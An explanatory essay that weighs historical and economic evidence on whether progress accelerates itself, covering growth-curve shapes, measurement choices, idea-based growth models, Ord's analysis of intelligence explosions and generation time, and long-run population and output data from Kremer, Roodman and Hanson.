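# Does progress in science and technology accelerate itself? The evidence, with the car as a case

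## What would count as self-accelerating progress

Progress in a field of science or technology is self-accelerating if its percentage rate rises over time because the field's own products speed up further improvement. The usual example is a computer that helps engineers design a faster computer. The evidence on whether any field has ever progressed this way comes from the history of world population and output, the sciences, microchips, machine tools and cars. Cars are a good hard case because a better car still needs roads, fuel and traffic rules, which don't improve just because the car does.

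*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the question of whether progress accelerates itself back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

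Interest in self-accelerating progress has revived because AI companies now use AI systems to help build AI systems. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the process that produces its successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened yet. Others use it for much weaker feedback loops. Salvaggio (2026) connects the current excitement to an argument from the 1960s in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

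### Good's argument and the natural reply

The argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage and adds that the process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. The first AI builds the second, the second builds the third, and each one also has to be better than the last at building AIs.

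In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to an "explosive development in science": build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, work up to that of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but admitted that his expectations might be wrong. In a note at the back of the essay, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so his standard was a comparison with past progress.

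The natural reply is that the past already contains many such loops. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that people have always built new tools using all the existing ones, including the newest. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips allow better simulations and let the design software take over more of the work, which leads to still faster chips. Naam grants that this is a direct feedback loop, in which the result becomes an input. Yet Intel's growth slowed in percentage terms as the company got bigger, and so did Google's. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2012 that science also builds on its own results but still advances linearly.

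This reply is good but incomplete. Naam's figures for Google cover revenue, employees and servers, which measure the size of a company. A company's growth can slow while its products improve faster than ever, so his evidence doesn't settle whether the chip loop sped up chip design. The forum essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* claims that every recursive process in the Earth's history has met some limit. This argument is weaker still, because a process can have large effects before it reaches its limit, as when a fire destroys a house before burning out.

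Defenders of Good can also answer that people did the thinking in every loop so far, and that human speed held the loop back. Vinding doubts that human engineers are by far the main bottleneck. He says that if the world had a million times as many software designers, chip production and energy would soon become the bottleneck. Both sides are making claims about what limits progress, and the history of earlier loops is evidence on that. If some of those loops did speed up, it matters what they had in common. If none did, anyone who expects AI to behave differently should be able to say which limit AI removes.

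### Four shapes of growth

"Accelerating" is hard to pin down because almost anything that grows appears to speed up on some chart. Four series of numbers, each starting at 10, help clarify the term.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20%, falling to 11% |
| Exponential | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 20% throughout |
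| Hyperbolic | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 20%, rising to 100% |
| S-curve with a limit of 100 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 47 | 64 | 78 | 80%, falling to 22% |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks as the total gets larger. Exponential growth adds a larger amount every year, which is why people call it acceleration in ordinary speech, but the percentage stays the same.

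Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The numbers in the table are 60 divided by the years left until year 6: 60/6, 60/5, 60/4 and so on. In year 6 the formula divides by zero and the value is infinite. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) gives a way to recognise the pattern, which is that one divided by each value falls in a straight line. Here it goes from 6/60 to 5/60 to 4/60, and reaches zero in year 6. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is only that the curve fits well for some period before something else takes over.

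An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off near a limit. The yearly additions in the table are 8, 13, 16, 17 and 14, so growth seems to be accelerating through the fourth year, but the percentage growth rate falls from the first year onward.

Growth counts as accelerating if its percentage rate rises, even if the value never reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does in hyperbolic growth. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, rising from 100 to 110, then 132, then about 172. If the pattern continues, the measure eventually outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date.

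With few data points, these shapes are hard to tell apart. The first three rows of the table are identical after one year, and after three they stand at 16, 17.3 and 20, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The evaluation organisation METR interpreted its measurements of AI capability as exponential growth since 2019, with any levelling-off far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the data then available and places the inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past. The paper makes no firm forecast of its own, and aims only to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

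Logarithmic charts also cause confusion, because equal heights on them represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward. Something that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year and multiplies more than 33 million times over fifty years. Its growth is not accelerating, because the percentage gain is the same in the last year as in the first. The same is true of Henry Adams's coal figures if the doubling time is fixed. They would never produce a vertical line at any date, because the doublings would have to come closer and closer together for that to happen.

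As Fisher and Severini describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", each technology follows an S-curve, each new S-curve is steeper than the last, and together the curves add up to steady exponential growth. Despite the law's name, this growth doesn't accelerate either, because its rate stays constant. Kurzweil has also made a stronger claim, which Ord mentions, that the long-run data already show doubly exponential growth, which would mean that the growth rate itself is rising.

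### Three tests

A field shows self-accelerating progress if the answer to all three of these questions is yes.

1. Does the percentage rate of improvement rise for a sustained period?
2. Does the rise remain after allowing for extra people and money from outside?
3. Did the field's own products cause it?

"Sustained" has no exact cut-off, but a single step up in the growth rate is not enough. On a logarithmic chart, such a step looks like a straight line that turns steeper at some date and then stays straight. Ord considers an AI that makes research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. The world would get a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous enough, but this would be a one-off gain, not a rate that keeps climbing. Levelling off later doesn't cancel an earlier acceleration. Ord finds it plausible that AI research will go from a slow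 exponential to a fast one and then flatten out, and the period of rising rates between the two exponentials would count as sustained acceleration.

We have to ask about people and money because a field can speed up just by adding more of them. Suppose 100 engineers improve an engine by 5% a year, and then the firm hires 100 more and the engine improves by 8% a year. The rate has risen, but each hundred engineers now deliver 4% instead of 5%, so research productivity, the improvement per unit of effort, has fallen. Some popular indicators don't separate effort from results. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, complains that the number of patents filed measures how many people work in a field, not how fast it moves.

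What counts as outside help depends on where the boundary is drawn. Most of the world economy is outside Intel, and Vinding stresses that such companies contribute modestly to that economy and depend on it entirely. Hardly anything is outside the world as a whole, and even a larger population may be the result of earlier progress in farming or medicine. The same extra researchers can therefore be outside help for one industry and part of the feedback loop for humanity. A claim can use either boundary, but it is wrong if it switches from one to the other partway through.

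Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. If weather forecasts got better at a rising rate because computers got faster, the acceleration would have come from computing, and that would be the place to look for a loop. Even a real loop may be too weak to matter. Intel's engineers use chips to design chips. To judge the strength of that loop, we would need to know how much longer the same design would take on the previous generation of machines, and whether the time saved outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

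### The same record on two scales

All of this assumes agreement on what to measure, and the choice of measure can determine whether progress counts as accelerating. Suppose a system's score on a test rises by two percentage points each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Errors | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
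| Questions per error | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | infinite |

The same test results can show linear or hyperbolic progress, depending on the measure. The number of correct answers rises linearly, with a growth rate of about 2% a year that slowly falls. The number of questions per error grows hyperbolically, with its annual growth rate rising from 25% to 33% to 50% to 100% before the value becomes infinite in year 5. Ord makes this point using mean time between failures, an engineering measure, and notes that an infinite value only means the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. He thinks METR's time horizon, which rates an AI by how long a task it can complete, is somewhat similar.

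Taking the reciprocal of a measure causes no problem, because errors per question fall by the same factor each year as questions per error rise. Two measures can give different pictures of the same progress when one is the other subtracted from a ceiling, as errors are 100% minus correct answers, or when one is the logarithm of the other. Chess is the standard example of the logarithmic case. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength. As Ord says, one could equally report that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports the same problem across AI research, where many measures with an upper bound are closely related to measures without one, and the two imply very different returns to spending on computing power.

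Ord notes that taking a quantity's logarithm doesn't change whether it goes to infinity by a certain date. It can change whether the quantity grows faster than exponentially, which is the property the first test depends on. A claim of acceleration should therefore come with its measure, preferably one that somebody chose before seeing the curve. It helps if the measure means something to users, such as the cost of a given job. A rise that shows up on two such measures deserves much more trust than one that appears on a single scale and disappears on another.

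### Better, or just more common

Improvement is a change in what a technology can do or what it costs to do it, while spread is a change in how many people use it. People often confuse the two, partly because user numbers are easy to find.

Fisher and Severini discuss a forecast of how far internet use would spread. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it is now near 92%. An S-curve was a reasonable choice, since a share of a population can't go above 100%, but the miss shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off while it is still under way. Fisher and Severini object to applying the same curve to the whole history of technology, which has no built-in maximum.

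The number of users can also grow faster and faster without any improvement in the technology. A telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one, which economists call a network effect, even though the hundredth telephone in a town may be the same model as the first. Conversely, once every household owns a refrigerator, sales flatten, but engineers can keep making refrigerators cheaper to run. Sales pay for research, so wider use may speed up later improvement, but we can't tell from user numbers alone whether it did.

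## How strong a feedback loop has to be

Economists who study how ideas drive growth have a standard equation for working out how strong a loop like Intel's has to be before progress accelerates:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the number of calculations a chip performs per second, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. R is research effort, and the constant c converts effort into units of A.

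The exponent λ (lambda) adjusts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the yearly gain. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the yearly gain, because some of them are working on the same discovery.

The exponent φ (phi), called the returns parameter, measures how existing technology affects new research. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains its sign in a short survey, *Growth* (1998). A positive φ means that past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that they make new discoveries harder to find, perhaps because people found the easy ones first. For instance, at φ = 0.5, quadrupling A doubles the yearly gain from the same effort, while at φ = −1, doubling A halves it.

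Acceleration is about the percentage rate, so both sides need dividing by A:

growth rate = c · R^λ · A^(φ−1)

With R fixed, the growth rate rises with A only if φ is greater than 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, the loop is still positive, because each improvement helps with the next, but the percentage growth rate falls.

### Forty years of constant effort

If a field starts at A = 1, grows at first by 5% a year, and never gets any more researchers or money, its later growth depends only on φ.

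| φ | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite | 20% |

At φ = 0.5, the yearly gain doubles over the forty years, from 0.05 to 0.10. People in the field would see their tools improve and their output rise, and might well call this accelerating progress. But the growth rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, so a positive feedback loop isn't enough to make the growth rate rise.

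With constant effort, growth is exponential only at φ = 1, where the help from better technology exactly keeps pace with the size of the task.

At φ = 1.5 the first doubling takes 11.7 years, the next 8.3, then 5.9, then 4.1, each about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 years, so the value becomes infinite in year 40.

### From Romer to Jones

The economist Paul Romer published the best-known early version of this model in 1990, with φ and λ both equal to 1. He kept the number of researchers constant, so technology grew at a constant percentage rate. He recognised that endless growth was more an assumption of the model than a result.

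With φ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, R, so if R grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) shows that this doesn't match the record. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with surprisingly little change in the trend. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom rose more than eightfold. If growth had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 1.8% to more than 14% a year.

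Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, therefore modified Romer's model so that φ could be less than 1. Steady growth then needs growing effort. For the growth rate c · R^λ · A^(φ−1) to stay constant, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(φ−1). If effort grows at n per year and technology at g, R^λ rises at the rate λn while A^(φ−1) falls at the rate (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

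g = λn / (1−φ)

With λ = 1, φ = −1 and effort growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 2% a year. If effort stops growing, technology keeps advancing, but its growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

A one-off increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If the same field, growing at 2%, suddenly doubles its research staff, and staff numbers then go on growing at 4%, technology's growth rate jumps to 4% and gradually falls back to 2%. A ends up about 41% higher than it would have been. Someone who looked only at the years around the hiring boom could mistake the jump in growth for the start of self-acceleration.

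Exponential growth is therefore also poor evidence of a strong loop. A field with φ = −1, where every advance makes the next one harder, can still grow exponentially as long as the number of researchers keeps increasing.

### Loops that run through research effort

Technology can also speed up research by increasing R. Better farming can feed a larger population, some of whom become researchers. A better product can bring in sales that pay for a bigger laboratory, and an AI system can do some of the research itself. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to A^β, so that β (beta) measures how strongly technology raises its own research effort. Replacing R with A^β in the growth equation, and folding any constant into c, gives

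dA/dt = c · A^(φ+λβ)

The combined exponent φ + λβ now does the job that φ did when effort was fixed. Growth accelerates if

φ + λβ > 1

With fixed effort, a field with φ = 0.5 and no duplicated work slows down, and its technology level reaches 4 after forty years. If effort rises as the square root of technology (β = 0.5), the exponent is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. If effort rises in direct proportion to technology (β = 1), the exponent is 1.5 and technology reaches infinity in year 40, as in the last row of the table. If duplicated work lowers λ from 1 to 0.5, effort that rises in direct proportion to technology gives only exponential growth.

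A field with φ = −1 and λ = 1 needs β above 2, so each doubling of its technology must more than quadruple its research effort. Few industries could expect their own sales to fund that much more research.

Ord shows how models of AI research use this route. If AI systems do the research, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. With computing power held constant, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so β equals 1 and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to meet than φ > 1. A field could therefore accelerate even if its ideas were getting harder to find, provided its own products did the research.

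The condition applies only to effort that the technology itself brought about, so a budget increase that a government grants for military reasons doesn't count.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In this equation, any combined exponent above 1, even 1.001, makes A go to infinity at a finite date. The curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at that date. Ord argues that such growth is harder to get than these models suggest.

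Part of his argument is that the equation allows nothing between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, because it always uses a fixed power of A. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, A can square itself every ten years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over forty years. The growth rate doubles every decade, so A eventually overtakes any exponential, yet it is finite at every date. The first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5.8, then 4.2, then 3.2. These times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, unlike the doubling times at φ = 1.5.

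Ord gives a case in which this could happen. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then A grows in this way. Ord later discovered that Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same form in 2003, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of equations produces this growth, and Ord admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of that range. He would consider the case minor if not for the time that a loop takes.

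### Generation time

In the growth equation, any gain in A speeds up research at once. In practice, engineers have to design, manufacture and install a chip before it can help anyone design the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time". He borrows the term from fields such as population studies, where it can mean the average age of parents when their children are born.

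If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains become. For A to reach infinity, generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers taking over the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The computers then do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. But a doubling might have a minimum time, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

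| Computer speed after | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |
| Minimum of three months | 2 | 4 | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Minimum of one year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

With a three-month minimum, the growth rate climbs from 41% a year to 100%, then 300%, then 1,500%. Growth then continues exponentially at that rate. With a one-year minimum, the rate rises only once, from 41% to 100%, and then stays there. Both versions have the same feedback and the same gain per round.

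A minimum generation time leads to exponential growth only if each round multiplies A by the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If the factor keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential. For example, if each round takes a year and adds the square of A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million after five years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one year. Ord therefore expects that when the gains keep getting larger, growth will normally be faster than exponential but have no asymptote, which the usual equation doesn't allow.

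This example also shows why doubling time can mislead. A's doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays at one year, so we can't conclude from ever-faster doublings that the curve is heading for a vertical line.

Even without a minimum, generation time may shrink too slowly for the total to stay finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that Solomonoff's argument works if machine speed rises with the square of the generation number, making the tenth generation 100 times as fast as the first. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, making the tenth generation ten times as fast, each generation still takes less time than the last, but the total time grows without limit.

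Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In AI, he estimates that designing a new chip-making technology takes decades and designing a better training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software wrapped around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so he expects the gains from that loop to run out quickly.

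The argument is convincing as mathematics, but it offers only limited reassurance. The practical effect depends on how short a round can get and how much each one adds. Even if every round took at least three months, the loop could still change the world beyond recognition. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Limits, complements and spreading effort

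The growth equation puts no upper limit on A. As Ord notes, diminishing returns of the usual kind can't by themselves stop A from growing. At φ = −1 and with constant effort, the field in the first table takes 990 years to reach a level of 10, but it keeps growing after that. Real technologies have physical limits. For instance, no engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion. To get an S-curve from the equation, one has to add a term that is negligible at first and cancels the growth near the limit.

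The equation also represents all of technology as one number, which hides complements. Suppose a job has two steps that take an hour each, and a new machine does one of them instantly. The whole job still takes an hour, so output only doubles. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones summarises a paper he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones, which argues that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Complements matter inside the laboratory too. Ten times as many chemists won't make ten times as many discoveries if they have to share the same instruments. In the equation this would show up as a low λ, even though nobody has duplicated any work.

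A rival group of models accounts for more of this variety. Jones describes how Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others kept φ = 1 but assumed that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. Researchers then spread out over more products, so the effort on each one stays the same, and so does growth. This could explain why eight times as many researchers didn't bring faster growth, even if the loop within each product is fairly strong. Jones objects that this explanation works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth accelerates, and if it rises faster, improvement within each product fades. The objection is fair, but the models show that a figure for a whole economy may be a poor guide to any one field, a problem that studying single technologies avoids.

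### Why φ is hard to estimate

Published estimates of φ vary widely. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts it at about −2 for the United States economy, assuming λ = 1, and at about 0.8 for Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. If λ = 1 in both cases, each doubling of US productivity would have to bring more than eight times the research effort for growth to accelerate, while each doubling for chips would have to bring only about 15% more.

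Some of this gap may come from the choice of units. If the diameter of the largest telescope mirror grows linearly, φ = 0 for diameter. The mirror's area is proportional to the square of its diameter, so φ = 0.5 for area. The border between slowing and accelerating stays at φ = 1, because exponential growth in diameter is also exponential growth in area, but the distance from that border depends on the units. Twice as many transistors doesn't make a chip twice as useful, so 0.8 for chips and −2 for the economy aren't on a common scale.

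φ and λ are also hard to separate. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, the record fits φ = −1 with no duplicated work (λ = 1) and φ = 0 with λ = 0.5 equally well. But the condition for a loop through research effort depends only on the ratio (1−φ)/λ, which is 2 in both cases, so β has to exceed 2 either way.

Research effort is also hard to measure, because countries and industries use ideas developed elsewhere. Jones points out that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't come only from their own researchers. Dividing such a country's progress by its own research effort would make its researchers look far more productive than they are.

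When φ is close to 1, even good data may not show whether growth accelerates. With constant effort and the same initial growth rate of 5% a year, A reaches 6.7 after forty years if φ is 0.95, 7.4 if φ is 1, and 8.2 if φ is 1.05. A modest error in measuring A could hide these differences, yet the growth rate rises only when φ is 1.05, and even then A takes 400 years to reach infinity. *Growth and Ideas* concedes that the evidence against φ = 1 doesn't rule out 0.95.

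φ may also change over time. A field could show strong returns for ten years and then use up its best ideas, or get past a difficult stretch and speed up. Ord points out that whether a curve ever reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out that it will. He still counts a combined exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know whether the exponent is rising or falling and how much shorter the generation time can get.

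## World population and output over the long run

The strongest historical case for self-accelerating progress is the growth of world population and output. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people. This loop increases research effort, meaning here the number of people who might invent something, so it can be strong even if inventions get harder to make.

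### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop from two assumptions. The first is about ideas. A new plough costs the same to invent whether ten people use the design or ten million. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can benefit from each one. Technology, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, P:

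growth rate of A = g · P

where g measures how inventive the average person is.

The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that the food supply limits population. On a fixed amount of land, each extra farmer adds less food than the last. Population grows until income per person falls to the level at which births only just replace deaths. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, population settles in proportion to the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people. This gives

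growth rate of P = 3 · g · P

Each time population doubles, its growth rate also doubles, so growth is hyperbolic. In the growth equation, φ and λ are both 1 and β is 3. The combined exponent is 4, far above the 1 needed for acceleration.

The Malthusian assumption fits the broad outline of history. Jones (1999) notes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, even though technology improved and population grew enormously.

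Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years, most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
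| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the whole series, annual population growth is about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. Kremer got similar results from the data after 200 BC alone, and population also predicted growth in three other sets of estimates. He points out that random errors in the estimates should weaken this relationship, because when an estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly.

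Kremer concludes that the acceleration depended on population. Existing knowledge could have produced the same pattern by speeding up invention on its own, but only with a φ of about 4. A doubling of technology, which the world experienced after the Second World War, would then have made technology grow eight times as fast, and no such increase occurred.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. These regions had almost no contact until about 1500. Larger regions started with more people, so if population drives invention, they should have advanced further.

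By 1500, the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming, elaborate calendars and 0.36 people per square kilometre. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers and 0.03 people per square kilometre. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance that the four surviving regions would rank in the same order on both would be one in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be one in 120.

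This is good evidence for a link between population and technology, but there are only five cases. A large landmass also has more climates and more species to domesticate, so land area could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. The model predicts the correct ranking but not all the sizes. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the real figure. The match also requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in his world data. He suggests that errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality may explain part of these discrepancies.

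### Infinite population in November 2026

Three electrical engineers noticed the pattern long before Kremer explained it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their formula was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. They gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. The exact day was presumably a joke, but the year did come from the fit, with a margin of five and a half years either way.

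World population is about 8.3 billion in October 2026, a month before the date. The formula gives more than 25 billion for 2020, when the actual population was below 8 billion.

For decades, though, the forecast did well. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* places the visible departure from the curve around 2000. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fallen, while the formula required it to keep rising, to about 3% by 1994. A population that starts above the curve can stay there for years after its growth stops accelerating as the formula requires, so the departure appeared in the growth rate about a generation before it appeared in the population total.

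### How rising incomes broke the loop

In the simple version of Kremer's model, population adjusts instantly to whatever technology can support, but real populations take time to grow. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in his essay *1960*, from *Slate Star Codex Abridged*, that even with no shortage of food, population can't do much more than double every generation.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this delay. As technology improves faster, population growth falls behind output growth, so income per person rises. In poor families, more income means that more children survive. Above some level of income, the effect reverses. Parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend raising children, so they have fewer, and population growth slows as people get richer.

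This matches what happened after the 1960s. But Kremer wrote a quarter of a century after population growth peaked, so his model explained the slowdown after the fact. The fall in birth rates also broke only the link from output to population. A richer world can spend more on laboratories and schools, so rising output might still speed up its own growth, even though it no longer speeds up population growth.

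### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman looked for such a loop in a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His series for annual world output, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

A simple example shows why output might accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy can add 4 units to each input in the next generation, taking them from 2 to 6. Output then rises to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

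Roodman let the growth rate depend on the level of output and added random shocks, so that a plague or a war affects all later growth. In his best fit, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories, including one in which output explodes by 3000 BC and others in which it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

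In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The smooth version of the curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Roodman takes the infinite output as a sign that the model stops working outside the conditions of the past, not as a forecast. For example, he assumes in his equations that inventions spread at once, when in fact they take time. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes more loosely that the human economy is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible route to another acceleration.

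He also checked how well earlier data predict later data. When he fitted the model to the years up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even when the fit included the growth before those dates, and the four figures since 1990 are all on the low side. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. The run of high results in the nineteenth century suggests that industrialisation was a break with the past that a single smooth curve can't capture.

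### Hanson's phases

Hanson (2000) had already proposed a model in which world output grew exponentially in each of three successive eras, based on hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate jumps with each new era but doesn't rise within an era.

An economy's growth rate can rise even when each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old economy produces 1,000 units and grows by 0.1% a year, while a new industrial sector produces 1 unit and grows by 3%. Total growth is 0.1% at first, 0.15% after a century, 0.8% after two, 2.5% after three and almost 3% after four. It rises because the industrial sector goes from a tiny share of the economy to most of it.

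In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman says Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps to a new phase in which output doubles within days or weeks. The phase model therefore isn't a reassuring alternative to the smooth curve, but it is weaker evidence because it rests on only two past transitions. Roodman also objects that nobody has a simple theory of why the phases follow one another, whereas Kremer's loop explains why a smooth curve should bend upwards.

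Some of the ancient output figures Hanson used were estimated from population growth, so they can't independently confirm what the population figures suggest. They come from DeLong (1998), who observed that world population growth rose in step with income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and used this relationship to fill a gap in the earlier income figures.

### How good are the ancient figures?

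Garfinkel checked the sources and found very little support for a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Other long series provide only a limited check. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used figures also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, according to *What We Owe the Future*'s "How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history" (2023).

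The acceleration in population growth before 1600 depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1. If it was 170 million, growth averaged about 0.04% a year over the previous ten thousand years and 0.07% a year from then until 1600. One of the alternative series that Kremer lists puts it at 300 million. If that is right and the other figures are unchanged, growth averaged about 0.04% a year in both periods.

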